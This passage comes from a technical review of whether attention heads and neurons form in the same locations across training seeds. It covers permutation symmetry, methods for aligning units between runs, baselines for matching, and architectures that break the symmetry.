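Trott therefore examined the individual heads at the end of training. Their locations varied much more than their timing. In Pythia-14M, the previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, Trott found some evidence of a peak in the middle layers but little other consistency.

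The timing result is also more robust than the location result. Trott repeated the analysis with other scores, such as the ratio of a head's attention to the previous token to its attention to the current one. The timing results stayed qualitatively the same, but the location results did not. Trott also infers what a head does from its attention pattern alone, without ablation, which means switching off a unit, or replacing its output with an average, and measuring what the network can no longer do. A head can attend to the previous token without the later layers using what it copies.

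### Why a changed layer needs another explanation

Permutation symmetry explains why a head's index within a layer changes from seed to seed. But the symmetry only covers reordering heads within a layer, so it can't explain why the head is sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

The layer must therefore depend on something in the random start, or in the order of the data, that doesn't change when the units are reordered. For example, it might depend on which layer contains the head that initially attends most strongly to the previous token. The layers need not be equally likely, so a head could form in layer 3 in half of the seeds, in nine out of ten, or in all of them. Trott suggests that training may have several attractors, which are solutions that different starts lead to.

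An experiment with one head per layer isolates this effect, because such a network has no head indices to reorder. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes several thousand three-layer transformers of this kind, trained on a task that only an induction circuit can solve. Such a circuit needs an earlier head that passes on information about the previous token and a later head that uses it. Three layers offer three possible pairs, so several circuits can compete. For each network, the researchers drew the initial strengths of two weight patterns at random between 0 and 0.6 and set the other patterns in their theory to zero. They then recorded how the winning circuit depended on these two strengths.

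Performing a task in a different layer can also change a network's outputs, whereas reordering the heads within a layer leaves every output the same at every step. Two runs that perform a task in different layers generally compute different functions, so they may differ in speed, accuracy or the mistakes they make.

### Six seeds with six sets of heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found larger differences in a small language model and tested the heads by ablation. The model has 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads, numbered from zero. Xu trained it six times on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model must recall a secret code stated earlier in the passage. It learned the task in all six runs. Xu also measured attention in one run and found that the important heads look back to where the code was stated, much as induction heads do.

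Xu found the heads by measuring how many directions each head's output takes across 2,000 examples. The measure, called the participation ratio, is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the outputs' squared size that lies along the i-th singular direction (the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them). The ratio is 1 for a head whose outputs all lie along one direction and 4 for a head that uses four directions equally. In seed s42, the ratio for four first-layer heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to more than 20 by steps 800 to 1,000, while the model was learning the task.

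At step 4,000, this network answered 84% of the questions correctly. Switching off the four heads reduced accuracy to 15%, while switching off four other heads in the same layer left it at 85%. Switching off any single head left accuracy at 60% or higher. In another seed, s271, the selected heads were in the last two layers. Switching them off at step 2,000 lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, while switching off random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

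The selected heads in all six runs were:

| Seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | – | – | – |
| s271 | – | – | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| s149 | – | – | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| s256 | – | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
| s123 | – | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| s314 | – | 7, 14, 15 | – | 0, 5 |

Head 13 of layer 7 appears in three seeds, and heads 2 and 5 of layer 6 each appear in two, which gives five matches when counted over pairs of seeds. If one run has *a* selected heads in a layer of 16 and another has *b*, they share *ab*/16 on average when the indices are random. Adding this up over all pairs of seeds and all layers gives 5.1 expected matches, so heads recur about as often as chance predicts.

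It is harder to explain why five seeds use only the last three layers and one uses only the first. The first layer can presumably solve the task alone because the codes come from a fixed list of 512 words, which a head can recognise without help from earlier layers. This difference in layers may also affect the results. On a harder version of the task, with longer gaps and distracting words, s271 reached 66% and s42 only 33%. On the ordinary task, s42 learned faster, passing 90% by step 1,000, while s271 was still at 53% at step 2,000. A comparison of two seeds can't show whether the layers caused either difference.

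One result seems to contradict the table. When Xu switched off heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 in the first layer of s271, accuracy fell to 25%, slightly lower than after switching off that network's own selected heads. Xu concludes that both seeds use these four heads and that s271 also uses later ones. But according to a figure caption in the same paper, switching off another seed's heads has no effect. The experiment on s271 also lacks the most useful control, switching off four other heads in its first layer.

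The symmetry argument suggests a simpler and more likely explanation: s271 depends on many heads in its first layer, and losing almost any four of them would do similar damage. The two runs have independent starts, so four indices taken from s42 are effectively a random choice of four heads in the first layer of s271. If each run relied on exactly four heads in that layer, the chance of both using the same four would be 1 in 1,820.

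The method also picks out the heads less clearly in some seeds than in others. In s271 and s149, the participation ratios of the selected heads varied by only 9 to 11 during training, which is less than the 12 for a head in s42 that Xu did not select. The evidence that the selected heads in s271 and s149 are the right ones therefore comes mostly from the ablations.

### A layer that repeats

The video networks mentioned earlier do have a layer that repeats across runs. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* follows nine runs at three model sizes and measures how strongly each head concentrates its attention on a few of a video's 16 frames. It selects heads whose concentration changes direction during training and ends clearly higher than at the first checkpoint.

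Two runs of the 760-million-parameter model, which has 448 such heads, yielded 16 and 23 selected heads. If these heads were placed at random across the whole network, the runs would share about 0.8 positions on average (16 × 23/448). They share five, which looks like strong evidence that particular positions repeat.

However, all five are in the first block, where each run has eight selected heads out of 16. Two random sets of eight would share 8 × 8/16 = 4 heads on average. The two main runs of the largest model give a similar result. They have 10 and 12 selected heads among the 21 in the first block and share six, compared with 5.7 expected by chance. The indices within the block therefore show no sign of repeating across runs. Head 15 of the first block appears in both 760-million-parameter runs, but it attends mainly to the next frame in one and to the previous frame in the other.

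The timing varied more than in Trott's study. Within each of these two runs, heads began to specialise anywhere from about step 2,000 to beyond step 60,000. The number of selected heads also differed between the two main runs of the largest model, from 75 to 26, partly because many heads lay close to the threshold. It is also uncertain what these heads do for the network. Switching off ten of them had no clear effect on the videos, but the available quality measure depended so strongly on the amount of motion that it could have missed an effect.

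It is still unclear why the first block is favored here but the heads for Xu's retrieval task formed at opposite ends of the network in different seeds. The video study measures attention patterns in general and Xu's measures heads for one task, so the results don't conflict, but neither result explains the other.

### Comparing model sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared Pythia models of different sizes and compared checkpoints of the same model. Neither comparison shows how much a result depends on the seed.

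The researchers used four tasks:

- After a sentence about John and Mary in which John gives someone a drink, the model should predict "Mary".
- The model should choose a pronoun that fits a person's name.
- It should complete the end date of a war with a later year than the start date.
- It should choose a verb that agrees with its subject.

For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers also searched each checkpoint for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that keeps at least 80% of the whole network's performance on the task.

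Most models learned the abilities, and developed the types of head that support them, after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the first task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Larger models didn't always learn faster. The researchers tested only the outputs of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which learned the first task at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

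Tigges and colleagues suggest that the timing repeats because all the models train on the same data, so a given task comes up equally often for every model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar match between Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for heads that may help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. These results make it more plausible that timing also repeats across seeds, but they can't replace a comparison of seeds, because a match between two single runs could be a coincidence and a mismatch could come from either the size or the seed.

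### Heads that change roles during one run

An ability can move from one head to another within a single run. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main successor head, which continues sequences such as the days of the week. It lost this behaviour toward the end of training, as head 0 of layer 11 gained it.

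The network's method stayed the same during these changes. The researchers distinguished three steps in the task with John and Mary. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a final group promotes the remaining name. To test each connection, the researchers disrupted one group of heads and let the change reach the output only through the next group. They compared the effect with that of disrupting every component that could influence the next group. Once the circuit had formed in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the three steps generally accounted for more than 50% of the possible effect, and the last step for more than 70%.

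In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement across training checkpoints in ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one run of Pythia-1B. The models had to continue phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". A model got credit for a phrase only if it got both the singular and the plural version right.

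The timing was again similar across seeds. At step 512, every model was below 2% accuracy. By step 2,000, all ten seeds of the smaller model were between 88.5% and 100%, and performance changed little after that.

Yao and colleagues tested each head causally, which Trott did not. Let G be the average difference in log probability between the right and the wrong verb. A head's necessity is the fraction of G that disappears after replacing its output with an average. Its sufficiency is how far the model moves toward the opposite verb when the head is given its output from the sentence with the opposite subject, as a percentage of the shift from changing the subject itself. In the finished Pythia-1B, G is 3.48. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 with an average lowers G to 1.15, so the head's necessity is (3.48 − 1.15)/3.48, or 67%. Swapping the head's output changes G to −1.25, while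 swapping the subject changes it to −3.48, so the sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68%.

Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, although the model's accuracy had barely changed. None of the ten smaller models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000.

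The neurons that process the subject were more stable. In Pythia-1B, the 21 most important neurons at step 18,000 had all been in a larger set of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. The network kept many of the same neurons but sent their information through a different head. The sets generally shrank during training, except in two seeds, where the number of neurons rose sharply when the loss spiked.

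Heads sometimes keep their roles. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter model whose training text switched from one collection of web pages to another. The same five induction heads passed the selection threshold at the switch and 8,000 steps later. The test was fairly mild, since both collections consist of English web text and the second phase was short.

When an ability appears can also vary within one run while its location stays much the same. Baherwani and colleagues used ablation to identify the 16 most important heads for copying each repeated sequence in Pythia-410M. In most seeds, the model relied on many of the same heads for different sequences, even when it learned to copy them at different training steps.

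The head that performs a function at one checkpoint may therefore not perform it later in the same run. If an ability has already moved to a later head in one run but not in another, the runs' final checkpoints will differ even if both go through the same stages. To compare where functions sit across seeds, we need to match the stage of training as well as the units.

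## Comparing checkpoints from different runs

We can compare two runs at the same stage of training by pairing checkpoints with the same loss or the same progress, as Mao and colleagues did, or by taking the first checkpoint in each run that passes the test for the ability in question. Even then, corresponding units can have different numbers in the two runs, so the simplest comparisons, which match units by number, are unreliable.

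### Errors from comparing index by index

A large distance between the weights of two runs is not evidence that they learned different things. The swapped copy of the two-unit network from the first section computes the same function as the original, even though their weights are 9.27 apart.

Averaging the weights is worse because it can erase a distinction that both networks make. If we average the two-unit network with its swapped copy, position by position, both hidden units become max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), with outgoing weights of 0.5. For the input (2, 1), both networks output 9, but the averaged network outputs 1.5. For (1, 2), both output −6, but the averaged network again outputs 1.5.

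For larger networks, researchers measure the damage along the straight line between two sets of weights w_A and w_B. The barrier is the largest value of

L(αw_A + (1 − α)w_B) − αL(w_A) − (1 − α)L(w_B)

for α between 0 and 1, where L is the loss or the error rate. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier is close to zero. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, trained pairs of VGG-16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The barrier between them was about 70 percentage points of error. Somewhere on the line, then, the mixed network got at least 70% of the images wrong, when pure guessing among ten classes gets 90% wrong.

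Like head numbers, probes don't carry over between runs. A probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to predict a property of the input. In the two-unit network, a probe with weights (1, 0) returns max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), which is 3 for the input (2, 1). In the swapped copy, the same probe returns the other feature, which is 0 for that input.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, measured the effect in language models. The only rotations and reflections of the residual stream that leave its function unchanged are reorderings of coordinates combined with sign flips, provided that RMSNorm keeps a separate gain for each coordinate and no two coordinates share the same gains in every layer. Sweeney applied a random reordering and random sign flips to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, then installed an adapter (a small set of add-on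 weights) fitted to the original model to classify film reviews.

| Adapter in the relabelled model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Copied unchanged | 62.2% |
| Reordered, signs ignored | 52.3% |
| Reordered, with sign flips | 94.4% |

The adapter had reached 94.5% in the original model. The relabelled model computes the same function as the original, so the entire drop comes from applying the adapter to the wrong coordinates.

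### Statistics that ignore the labels

One way around the problem is to compare only invariant statistics. The simplest are the loss and the predictions. For units, one option is the highest score in a layer, which Trott plotted for previous-token heads. A sorted list of all the scores keeps more information. Suppose four heads have previous-token scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 in one run, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 in another. The scores have a correlation of −0.95 when compared index by index, but both sorted lists are 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. From the sorted lists we can also see that each run has two high-scoring heads, which we couldn't tell from the highest score alone.

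Sorting two scores separately loses track of which values belong to the same head. If one score measures attention to the previous token and the other measures the damage from switching the head off, the sorted lists don't show whether the strongest previous-token head is also the one that does the most damage when switched off. It's better to keep each head's scores as a pair and compare the two checkpoints' collections of pairs.

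We can compare whole layers through their similarity matrices, K = HᵀH. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, first subtracts each unit's average activation and then computes

CKA = tr(K_A K_B) / √(tr(K_A²) tr(K_B²)).

This treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and it can fall to 0. (Some versions replace the dot products with another measure of similarity.)

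Networks A, B and C from the section on rotation all compute 5x₁ + 10x₂. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, the CKA between A and B is 1 because B's hidden layer is a rotation of A's. CKA can therefore be 1 even when individual units don't correspond at all. For the same inputs, the CKA between A and C is 1/√2, or about 0.71, because C keeps only one combination of the inputs, so networks that compute the same function can have a CKA below 1.

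CKA also depends on the number of inputs. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), widening the layers while keeping the number of inputs fixed pushes the estimated CKA toward 1, whatever the true similarity. If units respond independently and at random, and there are far more units than inputs, the activations for different inputs are almost perpendicular. Both networks' similarity matrices then come close to a multiple of the identity, and therefore to each other. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the inputs of one network many times, computing the score each time, and using the results as a baseline.

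### Matching units by their activations

Invariant statistics can't show which unit in one run corresponds to which unit in another. For that we have to align the runs first. Activation matching works on one layer at a time:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record every unit's activations.
2. Compute the correlation between each unit of run A and each unit of run B.
3. Find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation.
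4. Reorder run B's units accordingly, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it.

Here is a correlation matrix for a layer of three units:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three units allow six assignments:

| Partners of A1, A2, A3 | Total correlation |
|---|---|
| B1, B2, B3 | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.7 |
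| B1, B3, B2 | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5 |
| B2, B1, B3 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1 |
| B2, B3, B1 | 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| B3, B1, B2 | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| B3, B2, B1 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The best assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3. It leaves out the largest entry in the matrix, because pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with a poor match. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all, which would be impossible for a layer of 1,000 units.

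If we matched each unit of run A with its best partner, A1 and A2 would both be matched with B1, and the average correlation would be 0.73 instead of 0.70. Li and colleagues compared the two procedures in their image classifiers and found that both gave the same partner for most of the well-matched units. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. This may be because one network uses six units for a group of features, such as those for faces, and the other uses five, so the sixth unit is left with an almost unrelated partner.

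Correlation is convenient because it ignores how strongly a unit responds overall. Other measures give similar results. When Li and colleagues used mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. When residual coordinates may have flipped signs, the procedure has to maximise the absolute correlation and record the sign separately. In a test on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where the random relabelling was known, Sweeney recovered only about half of the correct partners from signed correlations and all of them from absolute correlations.

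### Matching units by their weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of run B that brings its weights closest to those of run A. In a network with one hidden layer, we can describe each unit by its incoming weights followed by its outgoing ones. For the two-unit network, these descriptions are (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 2, −2), and the swapped copy has the same two in the opposite order. Their dot products are:

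| | Copy's unit 1 | Copy's unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | −10 | 14 |
| Original unit 2 | 9 | −10 |

The total is −20 with the copy's units in their original order and 23 after they are swapped. The squared distance between the two networks is the sum of all their squared weights, which is 46, minus twice this total, so the swap reduces it from 86 to 0.

Deeper networks are harder, because the incoming weights of one layer are the outgoing weights of the layer before. Let A_i and B_i be the weight matrices of the two runs and P_i the reordering of run B's layer i. If we hold the neighbouring layers fixed, the best P_i is the best one-to-one assignment for the score matrix

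G_i = A_i P_{i−1} B_iᵀ + A_{i+1}ᵀ P_{i+1} B_{i+1}.

The first term compares the incoming weights of each pair of units, and the second compares their outgoing weights. The algorithm that Sharma and colleagues used starts without any reordering, visits the layers in random order, solves one assignment problem for each, and repeats until nothing improves. Layers joined by skip connections share a single reordering. The algorithm may not find the best possible solution. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) notes that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so doing so is presumably infeasible for large networks.

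Both procedures take little compute. *PLeaS* (2024) computes its permutations in about two minutes on one older graphics card, and spends most of that time on the activations. A third approach learns the permutation through further training, guided by the loss. *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as the most successful of the three.

Alignment can remove most of the barrier, which fell from about 70 points to between 3 and 8 in the VGG-16 classifiers. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, found that activation matching eliminated the barrier between fully connected networks if they were wide enough. In convolutional networks a noticeable barrier usually remained, and it grew with the learning rate. This could mean that the solutions really differ or that the procedure missed a better permutation. Measuring the barrier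 after alignment can therefore confirm that a good permutation exists, but can't rule one out.

Sweeney compared two language models with 10 million parameters, trained on the same text from different seeds. Reordering the residual coordinates reduced the loss barrier between them from 1.68 to 0.66. Also allowing sign flips, which gives the correct symmetry, reduced it to 0.42, still a quarter of the original barrier.

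### Alignment by rotation

If features are spread across units, even the best permutation may fit poorly, and a rotation can do better. Let H_A and H_B hold the activations of the two runs, with one column per input. We want the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖QH_B − H_A‖². Since Q doesn't change the size of H_B, this is the same as maximising tr(Q H_B H_Aᵀ). If H_A H_Bᵀ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. For linear networks A and B, this recovers the rotation between their hidden layers exactly.

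A rotation of a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 independent angles, so a good fit on the inputs used to find Q is weak evidence that the two layers match, and the fit has to be tested on new inputs. A rotation also mixes all the units, so we can tell which direction in run B corresponds to a unit in run A, but usually not which unit.

Sweeney compared the options on Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, two separately pretrained models of the same size, and scored each option by its R² on new text. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

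| How Sweeney aligned the two models | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same index | −0.97 |
| Best reordering, with or without signs | −0.74 to −0.72 |
| Best rotation | 0.15 |
| General linear map | 0.47 |

No one-to-one map between the models' coordinates works here. The models come from different generations, so they differ in more than their seed. Two runs of the same training recipe would probably match better.

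In the smaller models, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, 28 of 896 coordinates did correspond, with the same partner and sign in encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and programming tasks. Ten of them had a negative sign. When Sweeney disturbed one of these ten in one model and its partner in the other with the opposite sign, the outputs shifted in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.185. With the sign ignored, the correlation was −0.010. The resemblance was weak but held for all ten.

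### Why a best match needs a baseline

Every matching procedure picks the best partner from many candidates, and the best of many looks good even when there is nothing to find. With 100 independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units is typically about 0.1 in size. But the highest of 1,000 such correlations averages about 0.32. With 10,000 inputs it would be only 0.03, so this bias disappears with enough data. (Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so 10,000 tokens count for less than 10,000 inputs.)

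More data doesn't help with the other source of bias. Two networks that have learned nothing in common may still both have units that respond to bright images or to the start of a sentence, simply because the inputs vary in these ways. Their activations are truly correlated, but not because training led both runs to the same feature. Different baselines deal with different explanations:

| Baseline | What a score above it rules out |
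|---|---|
| Shuffle the inputs of one network, then match again | The search found a chance resemblance |
| Match two untrained networks | The design and the inputs alone produce the similarity |
| Rotate one network's activations at random, then match again | Any direction in the layer would match as well as a single unit |
| Use a random permutation instead of the fitted one | The order of the units makes no difference |

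An untrained baseline matters because units from different runs can match better before training than after it. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports this for all but its narrowest networks. Without the baseline, someone could have mistaken the correlations between the trained networks for evidence of convergence.

When Sweeney shuffled the tokens so that they no longer matched between the two models, the procedure still gave every coordinate a partner, and 49.7% of the matches had a negative sign. Finding that half the coordinates have flipped signs is therefore not evidence that the signs really flipped.

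### Whether one permutation fits the whole of training

In the twin run from the section on symmetry, one permutation matches the two runs at every checkpoint. For independent runs, Chijiwa formulated a strict version of the same idea. If θ₁ᵗ and θ₂ᵗ are the weights of the two runs at step t, there should be one reordering π such that

π(θ₁ᵗ − θ₁ᵗ⁻¹) ≈ θ₂ᵗ − θ₂ᵗ⁻¹ for every t.

This worked in wide two-layer networks but held only weakly, or broke down after hundreds of steps, in modern architectures. The type of network and whether it started from random or pretrained weights mattered more than the dataset. Even the weak resemblance was useful to Chijiwa, who took the updates from one run, reordered them and added them to a new set of starting weights. The resulting networks had nontrivial accuracy before any training of their own, and then learned faster than networks trained from scratch.

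Sharma and colleagues tested a weaker condition, that a single permutation keeps the barrier low at every checkpoint. They fitted the permutation to the final weights of two VGG-16 runs and applied it to all the earlier checkpoints. The barrier stayed between 3 and 8 points throughout. They found similar results with ResNet-20 and on other image datasets. The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence, because averaging can't make networks that are still close to guessing much worse. But the barrier also stayed low through the long middle of training, when both networks were already accurate.

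The two findings are compatible. Chijiwa's condition concerns each change in the weights, including the noise from whichever examples were in the batch. Two runs can differ a lot in these small changes and still stay in corresponding regions.

Refitting the permutation at each checkpoint can give worse results than reusing the one from the end of training. In the VGG-16 runs, weight matching failed to find a good permutation before about epoch 80 of 150, although the final permutation worked at those same checkpoints. The refitted permutations brought the early weights closer together than the final one did, so a smaller distance between weights did not mean a better alignment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the weights for features not yet learned are too small to have much influence on the matching. Weight matching relied mainly on large weights and aligned the layers near the input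 first. Activation matching found a good permutation earlier in training.

Benzing and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on pictures of clothing, found the permutation that best matched the first network's units to the second's, and applied it to the first network's starting weights. They then averaged these reordered weights with the second network's starting weights. The resulting network classified images significantly better than chance. This suggests that the starting weights already make particular units more likely to learn particular features, as in the teacher–student networks of Ren and colleagues. The effect was not noticeable in convolutional networks.

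Another option is to match neighbouring checkpoints within each run and chain the matches. Sweeney tested this on fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained model, with its coordinates relabelled in a known way before each run. The chain links two runs through their shared starting point. The table shows how many coordinates each method matched correctly.

| Model and length of training | Matching only the final checkpoints | Chaining matches two steps apart |
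|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1,500 steps | 60.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 200 steps | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1,500 steps | 70.3% | 66.9% |

An error in one link of a chain carries through to the end, even if every later link is correct. In one Llama run, two of the 750 links scrambled nearly all of the 2,048 coordinates. Keeping the relabelling from the first step was 100% accurate in every case, because coordinates don't change their index during training, so it is the best choice when the runs share a known start. Independently initialized runs lack this shared start, so they need at least one direct match between them.

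A fixed permutation pairs the same units at every checkpoint, but a unit's function can change during training. In Pythia-160M, a head in a later layer took over the role of the main successor head (see the previous section). If two runs make such a change at different times, a permutation fitted at the end of training will pair heads that do different things at earlier checkpoints. It therefore makes sense to fit the permutation late in training, apply it to all checkpoints, and check with fresh inputs whether the paired units still respond alike.

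### More than two runs

Matching each pair of runs separately can produce contradictions. Unit 3 of run A may match unit 5 of run B, which matches unit 8 of run C, while the direct comparison pairs unit 3 of run A with unit 2 of run C.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by aligning two networks with a third and then measuring the barrier between the first two. The barrier was much higher than when the two were aligned directly. It shrank as the networks became wider, but the permutations from direct and indirect alignment did not become more alike. Evidently, quite different permutations can give fairly low barriers in wide networks, so a low barrier doesn't establish which units correspond.

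*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) averages the unit descriptions of all seeds into a set of model units, matches every seed to them and repeats the process, so no single run has to be the reference. This guarantees consistent labels but not good matches, because a feature that only some seeds have learned is still matched to a unit in the others.

### What remains after matching

Li and colleagues made the first detailed attempt to count the units that have no counterpart. The share of units in one image classifier without any partner above a correlation of 0.5 in another was:

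| Convolutional layer | Units without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A unit with no single matching unit in the other network can still correspond to a small group of units there. In the first layer, a weighted sum of 4.7 units on average predicted a unit of the other network fairly well, and in the second layer 2.5 units were enough. The same method predicted the later layers poorly, and the researchers could not explain why.

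Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the search in language models and added a baseline. They compared the activations of five GPT-2 models, trained from different random seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron of another run, then subtracted the baseline, which was the highest correlation after randomly rotating that run's activations. They averaged this difference over the other four runs and counted a neuron as universal if the average was above 0.5.

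Only 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small and 1.23% in GPT-2 medium met this standard. These neurons usually have a clear meaning. Some respond to words that begin with a certain letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds in medical texts. Neurons that met the standard tend to have large weights and activate rarely, and their best matches in the other runs tend to lie at a similar depth.

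These percentages don't mean that the remaining 95% or more of the neurons have nothing in common across seeds. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 fails the test if a random rotation produces 0.35. The threshold also matters a great deal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same approach at three stages of training in GPT-2 small:

| Training step | Universal with a threshold of 0.4 | With 0.5 | With 0.6 |
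|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the universal neurons at one stage were still universal at the next. Most of them had therefore formed within the first quarter of training. Nandan and colleagues also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others, even though the others make up about 95% of the neurons. The effect was much larger in the first layer than elsewhere. This result is surprising, and I would want to see it replicated before building on it.

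*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of attention heads so far. The researchers trained small language models in 26 configurations, which differed in depth, number of heads, optimizer and the presence of feed-forward layers. They trained each configuration with two, four or eight layers 50 times, and each with twelve layers five times. A head's attention to each token of a prompt forms a table with the same rows and columns in every run, so the researchers could compare two heads without aligning them first. They took the cosine similarity of the two heads' tables and averaged it over 100 prompts. Each head's score was its similarity to its best match in the same layer of another run, averaged over the other runs.

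In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last layer. Deeper models had a larger drop. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth.

The score lets several heads match the same head in the other run. Suppose all four heads in a layer of run A attend to the previous token, while run B has one such head and three that behave differently. Every head in run A gets a perfect score, although three heads in run B have no counterpart. Scoring the heads of run B against run A would reveal the difference, as would matching the heads one-to-one.

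A score of 0.70 is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated heads can score highly. For example, if one head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far and another attends only to the previous token (or to itself, at the first token), their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is √((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n). This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability decreases sharply with longer prompts, and at least part of this decrease could come from the measure itself.

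Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, made the heads more similar across runs in a comparison of Adam with AdamW, a version that includes it. Similarity scores rose clearly in models with eight and twelve layers and in all models without feed-forward layers, while prediction quality hardly changed. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. This fits the linear theory, in which small weights leave fewer possible solutions. But smaller query weights also flatten a head's attention, and flat patterns resemble each other whatever the heads do. Comparing the increase in similarity with the increase for randomly paired heads would help separate the two explanations.

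The residual stream looked more stable than the heads in all these models. Part of this difference may come from the measures, because the researchers compared residual streams using CKA, which ignores rotations, but scored heads by comparing individual attention patterns. Still, we would expect similar residual streams if different sets of heads can supply the same information to later layers.

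## Fixing the assignment by breaking the symmetry or sharing the start

An intervention can show why features sit in different units in different runs, which comparing finished runs can't do. If a feature's index is random because the units are interchangeable, making the units permanently different should put the same features at the same indices in each run. If the starting weights determine which unit learns which feature, two runs with the same starting weights should agree without any change to the design. Researchers have tried both approaches, with partial success.

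### Units that can't trade places

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built networks in which training can't change some of the weights. Each unit has its own pattern of fixed incoming weights. If M has a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each fixed one, the layer uses the weights

M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where W holds the trainable weights and F the fixed ones, which are random numbers. All runs share M and F, but each run draws its own starting W. Reordering the units would now mean moving their fixed weights too, which training can't do. Lim and colleagues prove that in fully connected networks distinct patterns remove the permutation symmetry even if every fixed weight is zero.

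Their other design leaves all the weights trainable and changes the activation function to sigmoid(Fz) ⊙ z, where z is the layer's sums and F is again fixed and random. Each unit's output therefore depends on its own fixed mixture of all the sums in the layer.

Lim and colleagues tested the designs by averaging the weights of two independent runs index by index. The table shows the resulting loss barrier at the midpoint.

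| Network and task | Standard | Standard, aligned first | Fixed mixture in the activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, classifying papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

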